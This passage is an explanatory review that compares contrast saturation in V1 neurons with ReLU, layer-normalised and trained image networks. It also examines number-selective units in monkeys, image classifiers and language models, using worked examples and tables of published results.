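With the pooled divisor, the tilted grating produces a quarter of the response to the preferred grating at every contrast. With a ceiling inside the cell, that fraction would rise from about 30% at low contrast to 85% at high contrast, flattening the orientation curve.

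Division also predicts that a pattern that can't excite a cell can still suppress it. A second grating, or mask, at right angles to the first and with a contrast of m, adds nothing to the drive but enlarges the pool, so the denominator becomes 20² + c² + m². At c = 20%, a mask with m = 40% cuts the response from 50 to 17 and moves the half-saturation point from 20% to 45%. V1 cells do show this suppression. Further evidence comes from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, where responses saturate for large gratings but not for small ones. The small gratings evoke stronger responses, so a limit on the cells' firing rate can't explain the saturation.

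Differences in the strength of division could also explain the variety of curves. *Visual response properties of neurons in the superficial layers* reports cells with nearly straight, saturating and supersaturating curves in the mouse's superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, and suggests that they differ in how strongly the pool acts on them. A response declines at high contrast when the divisor grows faster than the numerator. For example, c² / (20³ + c³) peaks at a contrast of about 25%. *The potential importance of saturating and supersaturating contrast response functions* (Peirce, 2007) notes that saturation is usually thought to concentrate a cell's range of responses on a particular band of contrasts.

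The divisive normalization model has accounted for a wide range of single-cell recordings in V1 (Sawada and Petrov, 2017, *The divisive normalization model of V1 neurons*). But it is a formula for the cells' responses, and more than one circuit could produce the same curves. Chariker, Shapley and Young (2020), in *Contrast response in a comprehensive network model of macaque V1*, simulated one of V1's input layers in detail and reproduced its contrast curves. The simulation needed strong excitation and inhibition among the cells, which settled into a dynamic balance. In a different simulation, from *Power-Law Input-Output Transfer Functions Explain the Contrast-Response and Tuning Properties of Neurons*, the half-saturation point was 17.2% contrast for the input to the cortex but 5.6% for the excitatory cells, because inhibition from the network rose sharply at high contrast.

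### A ReLU network without biases

A network unit adds a constant, called its *bias*, to its weighted sum. Without biases, a ReLU network can't saturate. Users normally subtract an average colour from every pixel before an image enters a network. If this maps uniform grey to zero, halving the contrast of an image halves every input value.

Write x for the image at full contrast and cx for the same image at contrast c. A weighted sum of cx is c times the weighted sum of x. Multiplying a number by a positive c can't change its sign, so ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). The first layer's activations are therefore c times what they were, and the same argument applies to the next layer and every later one. Average pooling, max pooling and the adding together of two layers' outputs don't disturb it either. For any unit at any depth,

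f(cx) = c f(x)

In a simple example, the left half of a tiny image is lighter than grey by c, the right half is darker by c, and a unit weights the two halves by 0.5 and −0.5. The unit's activation is ReLU(0.5c + 0.5c) = c, so it has no threshold or ceiling, and contrasts of 10, 20, 40 and 80% give activations of 10, 20, 40 and 80.

An orientation curve measured at 20% contrast has the same shape as one measured at 100% and is exactly a fifth as high. The shape of the tuning therefore doesn't depend on contrast, even in a network without the division that Heeger's model uses to explain this property. Finding the property in a network is weak evidence that the network resembles V1.

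The network's choice of label doesn't depend on contrast, but its confidence does. Suppose the final scores at full contrast are 4 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", which the softmax function converts to probabilities of 88% and 12%. At 10% contrast, the scores are 0.4 and 0.2, and the probabilities are 55% and 45%.

### Thresholds and bends from biases

A bias of −15 gives this unit a threshold at 15% contrast, as in the first section's ReLU example. Its four responses become 0, 5, 25 and 65. If the preprocessing does not map grey to zero, the effect is similar, because the grey level adds a fixed amount to the weighted sum at every contrast.

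The threshold also makes the unit's orientation tuning broaden as contrast rises, unlike that of most V1 cells. Suppose the drive falls off with angle along a bell curve with σ = 14.7°, as it does in the cat cell from the first section. The drive then exceeds the threshold only within 11° of the preferred angle at 20% contrast, but within 27° at 80%.

Biases also make it possible to produce the plateau described earlier by subtracting one ramp from another. At contrasts of 10, 20, 40 and 80%, ReLU(c) − ReLU(c − 30) gives 10, 20, 30 and 30. The plateau is flat only because the two ramps have equal slopes. If the second ramp has a weight of 0.9, the output rises from 31 at 40% contrast to 35 at 80%. With a weight of 1.1, the output supersaturates, falling from 29 to 25 over the same range.

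In general, a ReLU network's response is a piecewise linear function of contrast, with a change in slope wherever some unit switches on or off. Training determines where these changes occur and whether the slope increases or decreases at each one.

### Layer normalisation

Vision transformers and most language models contain *layer normalisation*, which subtracts from a list of numbers their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

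y = (x − μ) / √(variance + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a network applies this directly to the two-part image. Pixel values now run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and c is a fraction, so the two halves have the values 0.5 + 0.5c and 0.5 − 0.5c. Their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 0.25c². The lighter half becomes

y = 0.5c / √(0.25c² + ε)

If ε were zero, the contrast would cancel. With ε = 0.00001, a common default, y is 0.85 at a contrast of 1%, 0.998 at 10% and 0.99998 at 100%. It reaches half its maximum at 0.37%, where the two halves differ by less than one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. Squaring y gives c² / (c² + 4ε), which is the Naka-Rushton equation with n = 2. Layer normalisation of an image is therefore divisive normalisation with a constant so small that nearly every visible contrast lies on the plateau. It divides every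 pixel by the same number, so a pattern half as strong as its neighbour remains half as strong.

The position of the layer matters. A typical vision transformer first converts each patch of the image into a vector and adds another vector, fixed after training, that marks the patch's position. Normalisation comes afterwards. If the fixed part has length b, the pattern contributes a length of cv, and the two are at right angles and each average zero, the pattern's share after normalisation is

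cv / √(b² + c²v²)

With b = 20 and v increasing by 1 for each per cent of contrast, the responses to the four contrasts are 0.45, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97. These look much more like the responses of a cortical cell. The division guarantees that the curve levels off, and training determines the contrast at which this happens by setting b and v.

Many image classifiers instead use *batch normalisation*, which has a misleadingly similar name. During training it divides by statistics of the current batch of images, but a finished network normally uses stored averages. These are the same for every image, so the layer only multiplies its input by one constant and adds another, which can't remove the contrast of an individual image.

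### Contrast in trained image networks

*How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018) tested eight object classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and Inception-V3, on ImageNet photographs at eleven levels of contrast. Contrast hardly affected the accuracy of some networks, including Inception-V3, as earlier work had reported for people, but others, including GoogLeNet, became sharply less accurate as contrast fell.

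To find where this tolerance arises, the researchers counted how often the winning filter changed with contrast in each of the first five convolutional layers. In the tolerant networks, changes were most common in the last convolutional layer before the first max pooling and least common in the fifth. The researchers suggest that one early layer absorbs the variation and keeps it from reaching later layers.

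By the scaling rule, lowering the contrast in a bias-free ReLU network whose zero point is grey shrinks every filter's response by the same factor, so the winner never changes. Changes of winner therefore suggest biases, a grey level other than zero, or a layer that treats activations unequally. But counting winners doesn't measure how the responses themselves depend on contrast. A filter can remain the winner while its activation falls to a tenth, so the stability of the fifth layer is compatible with responses that rise linearly with contrast as well as with responses that plateau.

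AlexNet has explicit normalisation layers. Each activation A is divided by

(2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

where S is the sum of the squared activations in five neighbouring channels, A's own included. For large activations the divisor grows as the power 1.5 of the activations, faster than the numerator. If all five channels are equally active, the output peaks when A is about 89 and then declines, so supersaturation is built into the formula. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* compared AlexNet's responses to simple drawn shapes with its responses to photographs and found that the two ranges became more similar after these layers, as one would expect from a divisor that grows with overall activity.

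*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) tested two large general-purpose image networks, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, for *contrast masking*, in which a strong background pattern makes a faint one harder to see. As the background's contrast rose, the contrast the networks needed to detect the test pattern rose at roughly the same rate as it does for people. The match was poorer for detecting a faint pattern on a plain background. The researchers suggest this is because natural images are full of overlapping patterns but rarely contain barely visible ones on uniform grey.

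The training images may not fully explain the masking. DINOv2 is a vision transformer with layer normalisation, and a divisor produces masking by itself. In the example with b = 20, raising the contrast from 10 to 15% adds 0.15 to the response, while raising it from 80 to 85% adds only 0.003. Testing an untrained copy of DINOv2 would help to separate the effect of the training images from that of layer normalisation.

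*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) fitted contrast curves and C50 values to hidden units. The networks were trained to predict recordings from mouse V1 rather than to recognise objects.

### Networks with a biological front end

Some researchers build retinal or cortical responses into the network. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) places a model of the retina, a model of V1, or both in front of two standard classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG16, and trains each version on small photographs from four random starting points. The retina model begins with light adaptation, which subtracts the local average brightness and then divides by it. The result doesn't depend on the overall light level, but it still scales with contrast. For example, a pixel of 0.6 on a background of 0.5 gives (0.6 −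 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2, and halving the illumination gives (0.3 − 0.25) / 0.25, which is also 0.2.

The model then splits into two pathways named after types of retinal cell. Only the parasol pathway has a second layer that divides by local contrast, because experimenters have observed this kind of gain control in parasol cells. The design therefore makes parasol units level off as contrast rises, but does not require midget units to do so. The classifier's robustness is the informative measurement because the design did not determine it in advance.

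*ConwayNet* (2026) has a more drastic first layer, which normalises each colour channel by its median and its contrast. The researchers fed trained digit-recognition networks both grey images with added noise and handwritten digits with reduced contrast. They conclude that the layer is "blind to the absolute contrast" of its input, and that a bound in the formula, not the image, determines what happens as contrast vanishes. The constant ε plays the same role in layer normalisation. Such a layer can't distinguish a strong pattern from a faint one and will amplify slight noise on an empty background.

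*A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision* (Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of ten facts about human vision for testing networks. One is that responses saturate with contrast, and others concern masking, which is stronger when the mask and the pattern have similar orientations. Of the three models tested, all with divisive normalisation built in, the one whose stages most closely follow human vision does best overall. For these models, the saturation item checks that the division works as intended, and it would be harder for a ReLU network to pass.

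### Built in or learned?

The worked examples differ in how much they leave to training.

| Design | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | What training decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | The slope |
| ReLU, bias of −15 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 65 | The slope and the threshold |
| Difference of two ReLUs with biases | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | Whether and where the curve levels off |
| Layer normalisation of the image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nothing |
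| Layer normalisation after adding a fixed part | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 | The half-saturation point |

In a ReLU network with biases, a plateau is evidence of learning, because other weights would have produced a response that keeps rising with contrast. Biases often start at zero, and the untrained network then follows the scaling rule exactly, which makes it a good baseline. If a network divides by its own activity, or its units have a built-in maximum, a plateau would appear with almost any weights and so isn't evidence of learning. The contrast at which the plateau begins may still be learned, so it is worth comparing the C50 with that of an untrained copy.

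The plateau might be a by-product of biases that the network learned for another purpose, such as ignoring weak and irrelevant patterns, rather than a way to cope with contrast. To test this, a researcher could train one copy of the network on photographs of widely varying contrast and another on photographs of equal contrast. If only the first copy develops plateaus, varied contrast is the likely cause. Adding a mask at right angles to the preferred grating can help distinguish division from a plateau made from two ramps. Under division, the mask moves the half-saturation point to a higher contrast, whereas a plateau made from two ramps stays where it is unless the mask also drives one of the ramps.

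Networks can learn divisive normalisation. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) replaces layer normalisation in a network with inhibitory units that can subtract from and divide the activity of the other units. After training, the inhibitory units kept the average activity close to 0 and its variance close to 1, using only signals from the previous layer. The training objective included a term that rewarded this, so the result shows that inhibitory units can normalise activity but doesn't show that vision requires it.

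*Properties of artificial neurons that report lightness based on accumulated experience* describes a small network with no built-in term for contrast. It was trained to report how a spot's brightness ranks among the brightnesses that occur in similar surroundings, as a cumulative probability. Those brightnesses are more spread out when the surroundings have high contrast. With a normal distribution, a spot 10 units above the mean ranks at 84% if the standard deviation is 10, but only at 60% if it is 40. A spot 10 units below the mean rises from 16% to 40%. In the trained units, high contrast in the surroundings likewise lowered responses to a preferred spot and raised responses to a non-preferred one, and recordings from living cells show both effects. The network learned from its examples to make the response to a given brightness depend on the surrounding contrast. The sigmoid on each unit's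 output doesn't produce that dependence, though it makes responses level off whatever the network learns.

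## Do image networks develop units tuned to number?

Some neurons in monkeys' brains respond most strongly to a particular number of objects, such as four dots, almost regardless of what the dots look like. In 2019, researchers who study these *number neurons* reported units with very similar tuning curves in an image classifier trained only to name objects. Other teams then found such units in untrained networks, and some questioned whether the units represent number and whether they matter for judging it.

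### Number neurons in monkeys

A neuron could encode number by firing more as the number of dots grows, or each neuron could have its own preferred number. In *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, Nieder and Merten (2007) trained two macaques to compare displays of 1 to 30 dots to find out which code their neurons use. A monkey saw one display for half a second, remembered it for a second, and released a lever when a later display had the same number of dots. Nonmatching displays had about 30% or 60% more or fewer dots. In control trials, the displays had equal total dot area or equal density, so the monkeys couldn't use that cue.

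The researchers recorded from 519 neurons in the prefrontal cortex and found that 150 were number-selective while the first display was visible. They counted a neuron as selective if its firing differed significantly between numbers but not between standard and control displays. Each selective neuron fired most for one number and gradually less for numbers further from it. These preferred numbers covered the whole range from 1 to 30, and 1 was the most common. Preferred numbers calculated separately from two halves of the trials correlated at 0.80, so most peaks did not arise by chance from the selection.

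The curves are lopsided on an ordinary axis, steeper on the side of the smaller numbers. They are more symmetric on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling covers the same distance. Square-root and cube-root axes fit the neurons' curves about equally well, so the data support a compressed scale but don't show that it is exactly logarithmic.

### Weber's law

According to Weber's law, the smallest difference a person or animal can detect is a fixed proportion of the starting amount. Someone who can only just tell 10 dots from 13 can only just tell 20 from 26. The monkeys' judgements followed this law. Their *Weber fraction*, which expresses the width of the performance curve as a proportion, averaged 0.42 and was about the same for small and large numbers.

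Bell curves on a logarithmic axis would produce this behavior. Suppose a neuron with the preferred number p responds to n dots with

f(n) = exp[−½ ((ln n − ln p) / w)²]

and w is 0.5 for every neuron. The response falls to half its peak when n is 1.8 times larger or smaller than p. For a neuron that prefers 4 dots, this happens at 2.2 and 7.2. For one that prefers 20, it happens at 11 and 36, so the curve is five times as wide on an ordinary axis.

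The slope of this curve with respect to n is its slope with respect to ln n, divided by n. If the noise is constant and the preferred numbers are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, the Fisher information of the whole population is therefore proportional to 1/n². The smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the information, so it is proportional to n, which is Weber's law. Neurons whose firing rose with ln n would also have slopes proportional to 1/n and would produce the same law, so finding Weber's law in the behavior of an animal or a network is evidence of a compressed scale but not of bell-shaped tuning.

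### Number units in an object classifier

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for the same tuning in an image network with eight convolutional layers. They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and it classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. They then removed the part that chooses a category and tested the rest of the network on images containing 1 to 30 dots.

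In the standard displays, the dots had a radius of about 7 pixels. One control set kept the total dot area at 1,200 pixels and the average distance between dots nearly constant. The other used varied shapes. When a display had more than four shapes, their outer boundary was always a pentagon with the same circumference.

Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met the criterion Nieder and Merten had used for neurons. About 78% of these preferred six dots or fewer, and monkeys' neurons also tend to prefer small numbers. The researchers averaged the tuning curves of units with the same preferred number and fitted a bell curve to each average. The width of the fitted curve increased almost linearly with the preferred number on a linear axis (r = 0.96) but showed no significant trend on a logarithmic axis.

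Nasr and colleagues tested whether the number-selective units carry usable information by training a second, small network to decide whether two displays had the same number of dots. Its only input was the activations of those units. It was right 81% of the time on new displays, compared with 50% for guessing. Like monkeys and people, it made more errors when the two numbers were close together or large. When it was wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of its level on correct trials. Monkeys' number neurons also respond less to their preferred number when the monkey makes an error.

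### Number units without training

Nasr and colleagues suggested that number tuning is a by-product of exposure to natural images. Kim, Jang and others (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, found it in networks that had not been trained on any images. In an earlier report, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, the same group (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) made an untrained network by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained AlexNet. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps the values that training produced.

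Networks with untrained weights also contain units tuned to number. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* used Nasr and colleagues' network design with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1, and 12.8% of the units passed the test for number tuning, more than in the trained network. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, likewise found more number units in untrained copies of AlexNet (7.7%) than in trained ones (5.7%).

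KAIST, the Korean institute where Kim and Jang worked, attributes the tuning to random variation in the connections between layers. Some units in the earlier layers respond more as the number of dots grows, and others respond less. A later unit that happens to add a rising and a falling input can have a peak, much like the bumps built from ramps described earlier. In this invented example, the later unit adds its two inputs and subtracts 2:

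| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Falling input | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Later unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The later unit responds most strongly to four dots. It has this peak only because its inputs level off, since the sum of two straight lines is another straight line. Inputs that bend at other numbers would produce peaks at other numbers.

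Nasr and colleagues had argued that rising and falling units are unnecessary. They found few such units (0.5% of the last layer and at most 2.3% of the two layers before it). When they set these units' activations to zero, the tuned units remained and accuracy on the matching task fell only from 81% to 77%. But they counted a unit as rising or falling only if it passed the number test, responded most to 1 or 30 dots, and had a curve that a straight line fitted with an R² above 0.5. A response proportional to 1/n falls as the number n increases, but a straight line fits it over their 16 numbers with an R² of only 0.46, so they would have counted it as tuned to 1. A unit whose response rises with number but also depends on dot size would fail the number test, but it could still help to build a peak in a later layer. Their experiment therefore doesn't rule out the explanation based on rising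 and falling inputs.

Some of the 3,601 units may not have bell-shaped tuning, since about a third of them preferred 1 or 30, the smallest and largest numbers tested.

If random weights are enough, learning to recognise objects can't be the reason for the tuning. The trained network's resemblance to monkey neurons is then weak evidence that it works like a brain, because a network that can't recognise anything resembles them too. These networks do show that number tuning doesn't require a dedicated circuit or practice at judging number, which helps explain why monkeys with no number training also have number neurons. But those monkeys, unlike a network with random weights, have spent their lives looking at objects, so their neurons may have become tuned in some other way.

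### What the significance test selects

*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* argues that the number units were identified through a statistical mistake. Nasr and colleagues tested more than 37,000 units with only seven images for each combination of number and display type. In the later paper's repeat of the analysis, about 2% of the units passed with 20 images per combination, and none passed with 80. The share also fell steeply in the untrained network.

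False positives can't explain these results. If no unit responded to number at all, a test with a 1% threshold would still pass about 1% of them, or some 370 units, however many images the researchers used. The original count was ten times higher, and the later count was lower. (Activations with many zeros don't quite meet the assumptions of the test, so the 1% is approximate.)

The better explanation is that the criterion excludes units that respond to display type, and seven images per combination can be too few to reveal a small effect of display type. Suppose a unit responds strongly to number, but its average response to standard displays is 0.2 standard deviations higher than to one of the control sets. With seven images per combination, there are 112 images of each type, and the difference is 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant, so the unit passes. With 80 images per combination,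 the difference is 5.1 standard errors, and the unit fails. The disappearance of number units therefore shows that every unit responds at least slightly to how the dots are drawn, but some units may still be tuned to number.

The same criticism applies to the monkey neurons, because Nieder and Merten used the same kind of criterion. If they had recorded thousands of trials per neuron, many of their 150 neurons might have failed it too. It would be fairer to compare how much of the variation in each unit's or neuron's response comes from number and how much from display type.

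Units can meet the criterion even when many images are used. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, using 9,600 displays of the three types. This training rewarded the network for ignoring exactly these differences in appearance. In that network, 68.4% of the units passed, and about 60% still did with 100 images per combination.

### Other cues and new displays

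Fixing one property of a dot display usually changes another. With constant total area, 30 dots must each be much smaller than a single dot. In both sets made from circular dots, the total length of the dots' edges rises with number, from about 44 to 1,320 pixels in the standard displays and from about 123 to 670 in those with constant area. A unit that responds to edges, as many units in image networks do, will therefore respond more to larger numbers in either set. With only seven images per combination, such a unit might still pass the number test.

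Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, measured the influence of such cues instead of trying to eliminate them. They gave deep networks and people the same comparison task, with displays designed to separate the effect of number from that of properties such as area and density. The networks closely reproduced human performance. Area and density normally change with number, so a network that responds partly to them may still resemble a person.

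The network trained to name the number of dots was 95.6% accurate on new displays drawn by the same rules, but its accuracy fell to 64.2% when the researchers increased the variation in dot size by 50%. It remained accurate for 1, 2 and 4 dots but made more errors with larger numbers. With 100 images per combination, no unit passed the number test on these more varied displays. The network could still judge number to some extent without such a unit, since its accuracy was ten times that of guessing among 16 answers.

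### Does judging number depend on these units?

The matching task shows that number-selective units contain enough information for many judgements. It does not show that those judgements require number-selective units, because Nasr and colleagues gave the additional network only these units as input. Training that network on an equal number of randomly chosen units would be a useful comparison.

Removing units tests more directly whether number judgements depend on them. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, found units in an object classifier that respond most to an empty display and less as the number of dots grows. Removing them specifically impaired judgements of zero. This doesn't show that the classifier uses those units to represent zero when it recognises objects. The units' response only falls as dots are added, so they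 may be signalling that little is present.

Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, asked whether dot displays had been the problem, since a network trained on photographs has had no training on them. They rendered scenes with up to 30 everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts, and trained networks to recognise the objects, give their number, or do both. They then tested single units on 16,000 images from three sets, including one with unfamiliar objects.

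| Network's training | Units that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 147 | 0.39% |
| Number only | 19 | 0.05% |
| Both | 71 | 0.19% |

With so many images, the criterion again excludes any unit that depends even slightly on the image set, so the low shares are weak evidence that number tuning is absent. Comparing the networks is more informative. The network trained only on number had the fewest selective units, most of which preferred 30, but it could classify numbers across the whole range, even with unfamiliar objects. The network trained only on objects had the most selective units, but classifiers that read number from its layers performed poorly. The count of number-selective units is therefore a poor guide to how well a network can judge number.

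Brandes and colleagues propose that patterns of activity across many units represent number. They cite a 2024 study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger in which excluding the number-selective units from an object-trained network improved the readout of number. Unlike the object-trained network that Brandes and colleagues tested, the one in the 2024 study did represent number. They suggest this was because it had to distinguish only six widely spaced numbers, while theirs had to distinguish 16 closely spaced ones.

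A population code could include units whose responses only rise or only fall as the number of objects increases. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, a review of research on animals, describes a network that Stoianov and Zorzi trained to reconstruct pictures of up to 32 objects. Its number-sensitive units responded monotonically, each to its own part of the image, like some neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys. The review describes this as a more general mechanism than units with preferred numbers, but notes that a brain could use both.

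### What training changes

In monkeys, the effect of training differs between brain areas. Viswanathan and Nieder (2015), in *Differential Impact of Behavioral Relevance on Quantity Coding*, recorded neurons before and after the animals learned to judge number. Responses to number in the prefrontal cortex improved once the monkeys were actively comparing numbers, but those in a parietal area, VIP, did not change. An untrained network may therefore be a better model of VIP than of the prefrontal cortex.

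*Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* found that learning reorganises number units in a network modelled on the brain. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compared versions of AlexNet with and without ordinary visual training, and concluded that a group code for the number of objects in real scenes depends on experience with pictures. It suggests that the network must first learn to separate objects from their background. Dots on a plain background don't require that step, which may be why untrained networks do so well with them.

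Cho and colleagues found that training AlexNet on photographs sharpened the tuning of its number units, raising their average selectivity index from 0.57 to 0.95. But when a simple classifier used the layer's activations to choose the display with more dots, it scored 84.5% with the untrained network and 85.4% with the trained one. This small difference explains why dot displays had made training look unimportant.

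The researchers then tested whether the networks could pick which display of black and white dots had the higher proportion of white dots. The display with the higher proportion can have fewer white dots, as when three of four dots are white in one display and five of ten in the other. Young children often get such cases wrong. On these trials, the untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the trained network scored 60.6%.

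To explain the difference, Cho and colleagues looked for the directions in activation space along which the average response changes with number, and those along which it changes with proportion. In all 12 network designs they tested, training increased the angle between the two sets of directions. It also reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of number and proportion. They then altered the activations of trained networks to change the angle and the overlap separately. More overlap made both quantities harder to read out. A larger angle had little effect on accuracy, but deleting the directions for one quantity then did less damage to the readout of the other.

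This separation can develop without training on photographs. Training on computer-generated patterns with varied geometric structure produced more of it than label-free training on photographs, and networks trained on photographs with shuffled labels had less of it than untrained networks. Separation also does not fully predict performance. A network trained on images of random noise scored 72.5% on the conflict trials despite having far more overlap than the network trained on photographs. Its accuracy over all trials, however, was only 56.4%, compared with 75.2% for the network trained on photographs.

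Image networks also supply the visual input to models that answer questions about pictures, and these models often miscount. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) tested such models with 10,800 controlled images. Probes could recover number from early layers of the image networks, and the differences between models arose mainly later, when the language part produced an answer. The probe results do not show that the models use this early information to count.

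## How do language models respond to growing numbers and counts?

A picture of 17 dots contains 17 separate things, but a sentence can express the same quantity with the symbol "17", which is no bigger than "16" on the page. A language model has to learn from how people use these symbols that 17 lies between 16 and 18. If a unit's activation changes with the number in a sentence, the unit may be responding to the magnitude or only to the symbol.

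A unit that detects a leading digit 1 can easily be mistaken for one tuned to numerical size. Over the numbers 1 to 40, it is active for 1 and for 10 to 19. Apart from the response to 1, its tuning curve looks like a broad bump centred between 14 and 15.

Models also differ in how they tokenize numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) used 26 test numbers between 1 and 1,000. Llama-3 represents 25 of them as single tokens, each with its own learned vector. Mistral-7B splits them into digits, so the last token of "17" is "7", and the model must get the 1 from the previous token. An activation recorded at the last token may therefore reflect the whole number in Llama-3 but mainly the final digit in Mistral-7B, especially in early layers.

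### Compressed number lines

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for magnitude in whole layers instead of single units. They tested whether numbers lie in order along a direction in activation space, and how far apart they are. They took numbers from clusters around successive powers of ten and put each one at the end of a short copying pattern, such as "12=12, 97=97, 1004=1004, 103=". They recorded the activations at the last equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model then repeated correctly.

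Principal component analysis then gave them the single direction along which a layer's activations varied most. To describe the spacing, they fitted the gap between each cluster and the next with the formula

gap = α × βⁱ

where i counts the powers of ten. On an evenly spaced number line, every gap is ten times as long as the one before, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line all gaps are equal and β is 1. If β is below 1, the gaps shrink, and the line is even more compressed than a logarithm.

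As a control, they repeated the procedure with random strings of letters that had as many tokens as the numbers. The table shows the results for the layer where the main direction accounted for the most variation. "Order" is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the items lie in perfect order.

| Model | Order, numbers | β, numbers | Order, letters | β, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
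| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Five of the six models keep the numbers in order on a strongly compressed line. Even a β of 1.33 is far from the 10 of a linear scale and corresponds to a coordinate that grows as n to the power 0.12, though AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the models with the highest β as closer to linear. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction doesn't keep the numbers in order, so its β means little.

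In Pythia and Mistral, meaningless letter strings also lie in order, with shrinking gaps. Length could therefore explain part of the result in these two models, because a number gains one digit with every power of ten. A direction that measured only the number of digits would have a β of exactly 1. This explanation is less plausible for LLaMA-2 and GPT-2, where the letter strings are only weakly ordered.

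The researchers also tried partial least squares, which receives the correct numbers and looks for a direction that varies with them. This gave a β between 1.15 and 4.65 in five models and about 15, with a large uncertainty, in Mistral. They conclude that only principal component analysis reveals systematic compression, but by their own scale the five lower values also indicate compression, only weaker. Both results can be correct, because partial least squares receives the numbers and can therefore pick out a minor direction with more even spacing.

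Cacioli tested the effect of length more directly. He placed the 26 numbers in five carrier sentences, averaged the activations for each number and computed the distance between every pair. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, the difference between the two logarithms accounted for 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, and the plain difference for 14 to 32%. When the analysis included both the logarithm and the number of digits, the logarithm by itself accounted for 55 to 63% and the number of digits by itself for 8 to 15%. Length alone therefore does not explain the compressed scale in the models he tested.

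Cacioli found no sign that a periodic code was needed in addition to the logarithmic scale, but his test numbers could hardly have revealed one. Every test number above 15 is a multiple of 10, and a wave with a period of 2, 5 or 10 has the same value at every multiple of 10. The waves that Feucht and colleagues found in a Llama model could therefore exist alongside the logarithmic scale without affecting these distances much.

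He also tested whether the model uses the scale. While the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", he pushed its activations along a direction that tracks the logarithm of the number. In layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing is clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, many directions fit the logarithm perfectly, so he may have pushed along the wrong one in layer 23. Still, clear spacing in a layer is weak evidence that the model compares numbers there.

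### Number neurons in 17 models

The distance between a layer's representations of two numbers depends on all the layer's units, and ramp-shaped and bell-shaped tuning curves can produce the same distances. Wu and colleagues therefore measured individual neurons. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, on the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40, and recorded each neuron's activation at the digits.

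They first found the neuron whose activation had the strongest linear correlation with n on some of the numbers, then measured its correlation on the rest. They repeated this for five random splits. The best neuron's held-out correlation was between 0.68 and 0.98, depending on the model, which is far above chance.

Every neuron that this method selected had a monotonic curve, which ranking by linear correlation makes almost certain. The bell curve from the section on measurement has a peak at 18 and a width of 6. Over the numbers 1 to 40, the rise on one side cancels most of the fall on the other, so its correlation with n is only −0.23 and any moderately noisy ramp would rank above it.

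Wu and colleagues then fitted a parabola, a + bn + cn², which can rise, fall, or do both. They fitted it on the even or odd numbers, scored it on the others, and kept the 30 best-scoring neurons in each model. They called a neuron bell-shaped if, over all 40 numbers, the parabola peaked between 5 and 36 and its R² was more than 0.15 higher than a straight line's.

| Family | Sizes (billions) | Bells among the best 30 | Digit–word correlation |
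|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 17, 20, 23, 43% | 0.64, 0.64, 0.65, 0.69 |
| Phi | 3.8, 14 | 13, 27% | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Mistral | 8, 24 | 17, 40% | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Gemma | 9, 27 | 23, 0% | 0.69, 0.51 |
| Qwen | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32, 72 | 10, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0% | 0.55, 0.45, 0.46, 0.38, 0.01, 0.36, 0.64 |

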